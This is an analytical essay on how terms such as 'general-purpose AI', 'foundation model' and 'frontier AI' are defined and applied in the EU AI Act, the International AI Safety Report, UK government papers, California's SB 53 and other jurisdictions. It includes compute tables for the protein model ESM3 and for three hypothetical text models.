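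The legal argument is about "significant generality", which the Act does not define. ESM3 generates new sequences, predicts structures, annotates functions and performs several other tasks, all within protein biology. The Report's interim edition counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because of that kind of breadth. Recital 98 also supports classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, since every version has more than a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision. The Guidelines' language requirement counts against this classification, because it concerns what a model generates, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues somewhat overstate this point when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. Users can include keywords describing a protein's function, though this input does not affect whether ESM3 meets the requirement.

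Their figures for compute are wrong. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it, and they put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens. The usual approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size and that many tokens. The preprint they cite, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), gives the larger figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. Even 6.5 × 10^21 is too high for the small model, because the 771 billion are the unique tokens used for the largest one. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in the supplement to the published version of that paper, list the compute for each size:

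| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Tokens in training | Training compute | Position relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 1.4 billion | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | about 150 times below |
| Small, open release | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | about 37 times below |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | about 4 times below |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | about 11 times above |

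The argument holds for the large model, which has more than enough compute and misses the criterion only because of the language requirement. The small and medium models meet neither the compute threshold nor the language requirement. One of the paper's proposed remedies is to remove the language requirement from the Guidelines. That would bring in the large model, which users can reach only through the developer's filtered service, but not the open model, which anyone can download. To cover the open model, the Commission would have to accept breadth within a single field as generality and then treat the model as an exception to the compute threshold. Designating it as a systemic risk would be a further step, although Annex XIII does mention biological sequences.

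The open model may also be a poor candidate for the upper tier. Its developers filtered its training data to make it less useful for work on viruses. Hayes and colleagues report that its accuracy in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins then fell to that of a simple baseline that uses no information about the protein family, while its results on other proteins hardly changed. The filtering doesn't rule out every misuse, but it weakens the case for starting with this version.

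### Enforcement, and models that stay in-house

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. It issued its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the duties do not yet apply to some well-known older models.

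There is also a dispute over models that a company trains and uses but never releases. The duties depend on placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. On a literal reading, a company that uses a model only internally has not supplied it to anyone, and the research exception still covers the model. The European Commission, however, counts internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

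The wider view is sensible where customers depend on the hidden model, as when a bank screens loan applicants with a model it trained for itself. It is harder to apply to an AI company whose unreleased model writes code for its products or helps train the next model. The company could reasonably call this research and development, and the Commission could reply that the public product would not exist without it. If "essential" covers every tool that contributes to a product, the research exception covers very little. But limiting the word to models that serve customers directly would let a company run its most capable model for months without the EU requiring a risk assessment, even though the model could be stolen in that time. The Guidelines define a model's lifecycle as starting with the main pre-training run, which favours early precautions, but only if the Act applies to the model at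 all. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

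## Why the International AI Safety Report uses the term, and how the rival terms differ

The Report began as a study of "frontier AI". The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (chair's statement, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

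Three months later, ministers "re-branded" the project as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in a UK government press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (1 February 2024). Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, still spoke of "frontier AI" in the same release. The project's rules, published that day as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), refer to "advanced AI" without defining it and never mention general-purpose AI. They gave Bengio, as Chair, the final decision on scope and wording, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by governments.

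The interim edition, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), followed in May 2024. It kept "advanced AI" in the title but focused only on general-purpose AI. According to the introduction, it leaves out narrow AI because the writers had little time, general-purpose AI had progressed fastest, and the risks of general-purpose AI were less studied. The 2025 edition no longer mentions the shortage of time but has the same scope, so time was probably not the main reason.

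These reasons explain the choice of subject, and they would apply equally if the report called it "frontier AI" or "foundation models". Neither the project's rules nor the passages on scope in the three editions explain the choice of term.

Two further explanations are guesses that no published document confirms. The obvious one is EU influence. EU negotiators had settled on "general-purpose AI" in December 2023, the panel included a nominee from the European Commission, and Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". The panel came from 30 countries, most of them without a leading AI company, and may also have preferred a term that didn't single out the leaders.

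More simply, the phrase may have come from the summit's own papers. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and are at least as good as the most advanced models of the day. Bengio was one of its reviewers. The interim edition's short definition of general-purpose AI, "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks", uses the same phrase, while the Act uses "a wide range of distinct tasks". This suggests a link to the discussion paper, though the interim edition also uses "wide range" in places.

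The change of term made little difference to the main focus. The interim edition concentrated on general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and the British discussion paper had defined frontier AI in almost the same way. The two documents differ on specialised models. The discussion paper excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 as "powerful narrow AI", but the interim edition, published six months later, listed it as general-purpose.

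### The narrower focus of 2026

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) still covers general-purpose AI but concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Report thus uses "frontier" again, this time to select risks. As a result, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives two reasons for focusing on the frontier. Evidence is thinnest there, so a careful scientific review was expected to be most useful. The focus was also meant to complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers environmental implications and human rights among its seven areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel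 releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour is sensible, but someone who reads only the 2026 edition could wrongly conclude that biased outputs are not a risk of general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition described them as an already well-established harm.

The 2026 edition also has a chapter on "systemic risks", which the Act defines differently. In the Report, these risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and the chapter covers two: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically. In the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Help with building a biological weapon could be a systemic risk under the Act, but the Report puts it under "malicious use". If cheap, unremarkable models put millions of people out of work, the Report would call that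 a systemic risk, but it would not easily fit the Act's definition. The Report notes the difference in a footnote and in the glossary.

### Foundation models

Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for any model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition is based on how a model is trained and what others can build on it.

BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was one of Stanford's examples of a foundation model. Like other models that need fine-tuning before they are much use, it fits the Act's definition badly. It does count as general-purpose AI under the Report's definition, which is closer to Stanford's because it includes models that people can adapt to many tasks.

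The term's weakness is that "broad" is vague. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tried to define it precisely enough for a law. They suggested that data is broad if it bears on many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a web crawl would qualify but a set of weather records would not. They were not satisfied with this definition and doubted that the concept was fit for regulation. But they noted that judges and regulators often have to apply vague concepts, and that a regulator could instead list the kinds of model or behaviour that count, such as competently answering questions on many topics.

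California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines "foundation model" in almost the same words that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and the EU then dropped. The definition's vagueness matters less in California because the law's main duties depend on a second, purely numerical test.

### Frontier AI

Two definitions of "frontier AI" from 2023 are easy to confuse. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The British definition doesn't mention danger and instead compares a model with the most advanced models of its time.

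Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their category, frontier AI, with the one in the EU's draft AI Act. They considered it a related but narrower class.

A definition based on danger fits the purpose of a safety law, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to judge whether a model could be dangerous to know whether the rules cover it, and the rules are meant to apply before the developer trains the model. Some of the paper's authors therefore preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. Regulators might identify such work by whether it uses more training compute than any system already in use. This definition is easier to check, but it also covers harmless models, which the authors accepted as a likely drawback of any workable definition.

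Other sources define frontier AI differently. One definition quoted in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) requires a model to be near or above the average of the most capable existing models and also to differ from them in scale or design, so a close copy of a leading model would not qualify. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) counts any cutting-edge or highly capable GPAI or foundation model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term beyond the most capable general-purpose AI to include models at the frontier of a specialised field, along with the agents and robots that people build on them.

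### How a model leaves the frontier

Under the British definition, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because the best models improve until it no longer matches them. In 2023 the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its main examples. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 list of language models includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An unchanged copy of GPT-4 from 2023 would still be a general-purpose model and a foundation model, but it would no longer be frontier AI.

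The main objection to a relative definition is that a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If a model could help an amateur make a weapon on the day of its release, it can still do so two years later, when more people may have copies of it. Defenders usually reply that new dangers appear first in the most capable models, so scarce attention should go there. This argument helps in deciding what to test next, but it is less useful for deciding when a company's duties should end.

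Under Anderljung and colleagues' definition, a rival's progress does not affect whether a model counts as frontier AI, but a model can stop counting if society's defences improve. For example, a vaccine or better software security might make a once-dangerous ability manageable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* bases the boundary partly on a model's tools and permissions, so an older model could plausibly reach the frontier when someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

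### California's fixed line

SB 53 uses a fixed threshold instead of the comparison, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anderljung and colleagues had used the same figure as an example two years earlier. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model they release, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

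The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This deals with a loophole that had worried Anderljung and colleagues, in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and another trains it further.

In California, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however old it gets. The problem is that, as with the EU's thresholds, better training methods may let a dangerous model fall below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls automatically as models improve on standard tests. California's legislators chose instead to have the state's Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the definition. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. The legislators also acknowledged in the law that models behind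 the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They kept the threshold high for now to avoid burdening smaller companies.

### Three models under each term

Suppose three companies each train a text model on a broad crawl of the web and sell access to it in the EU and California. All three models can competently write, translate, summarise and code. They differ in training compute: 3 × 10^23, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. The table classifies them as of December 2026.

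| Term | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (the Report) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (the Act) | Yes, lower tier | Yes, presumed systemic risk | Yes, presumed systemic risk |
| Foundation model (Stanford) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI (Anderljung and colleagues) | Only if it could be dangerous | Only if it could be dangerous | Only if it could be dangerous |
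| Frontier AI (UK government) | Almost certainly not | Probably not, though plausible in 2023 | Depends on its rivals |
| Frontier model (SB 53) | No | No | Yes |
| Advanced AI | No fixed line | No fixed line | No fixed line |

The middle model's legal treatment depends on which term a law uses. In the EU, its provider has the upper tier's duties unless the Commission grants an exemption, but in California the model does not count as a frontier model.

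The largest model in the table is a frontier model under California's definition but may not be under the British one. The 2025 edition of the Report projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest. If the largest model in 2023 used 3 × 10^25 operations, that projection implies that some models would now use about 3 × 10^27, ten times as much as the largest in the table. Compute is only a rough guide, since good data and better algorithms can make up for a smaller training run.

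The term "advanced AI" doesn't help distinguish general-purpose AI, frontier AI and foundation models. It would be a poor basis for legal duties because it doesn't make clear which models are covered. It was a reasonable choice for the title of a report whose Chair had not yet decided the scope. The interim edition treats general-purpose AI as only one type of advanced AI.

### Does "general-purpose" select the right thing?

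The main objection to the term "general-purpose AI" is that it classifies systems by breadth rather than danger. It puts the smallest model in the table in the same class as the largest, and it excludes narrow systems that may be more dangerous than either. Anderljung and colleagues cite a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers instructed to look for toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

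Adding a second test answers the first half of the complaint well. The Act does this with its upper tier, and the Report does it by concentrating on the most capable systems. On narrow systems, Anderljung and colleagues reply that a tool built to find poisons has a foreseeable purpose, so more targeted laws can deal with it. But a single general-purpose model, as the 2025 edition explains, may give medical advice, check code for weaknesses and generate photos, and its developers cannot anticipate every use or test for it. Breadth is therefore a good reason to regulate the model as well as its uses, though it is little help in deciding how strict the rules should be.

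People also keep confusing "general-purpose AI" with AGI, a problem that "foundation model" and "frontier AI" mostly don't have. The best remedy is to define the term at the start, as the Report does.

### What other governments call it

Governments have not settled on a shared definition of general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, among them the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the UK. Seventeen had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a sub-class such as generative AI, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none.

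The researchers found 52 definitions and checked each for six features, such as large scale, training on vast unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. More than two thirds of the definitions did not mention variety of tasks. The most common feature, training on unlabelled data, appeared in 22. The most common term was "generative AI", which covers models that produce text, images, audio or video. Eighteen definitions had none of the six features because they described generative AI only by its output. Defining the term this way may be enough for a government worried about fake videos, but it would cover a program that only generates songs and could miss a versatile model that analyses data without creating content.

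Only the EU and South Korea went beyond such descriptions, by adding a capability threshold and allowing authorities to designate particular models. Fifteen of the twenty binding legal instruments in the survey imposed obligations without defining general-purpose AI or any equivalent.

The EU was also the only jurisdiction whose definitions covered all six features. Schwab and colleagues caution that this partly reflects their method, since they built the framework from the Act and from work by the OECD and the G7. Their count of seventeen is also generous, because it includes Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, where they found only a definition of generative AI.
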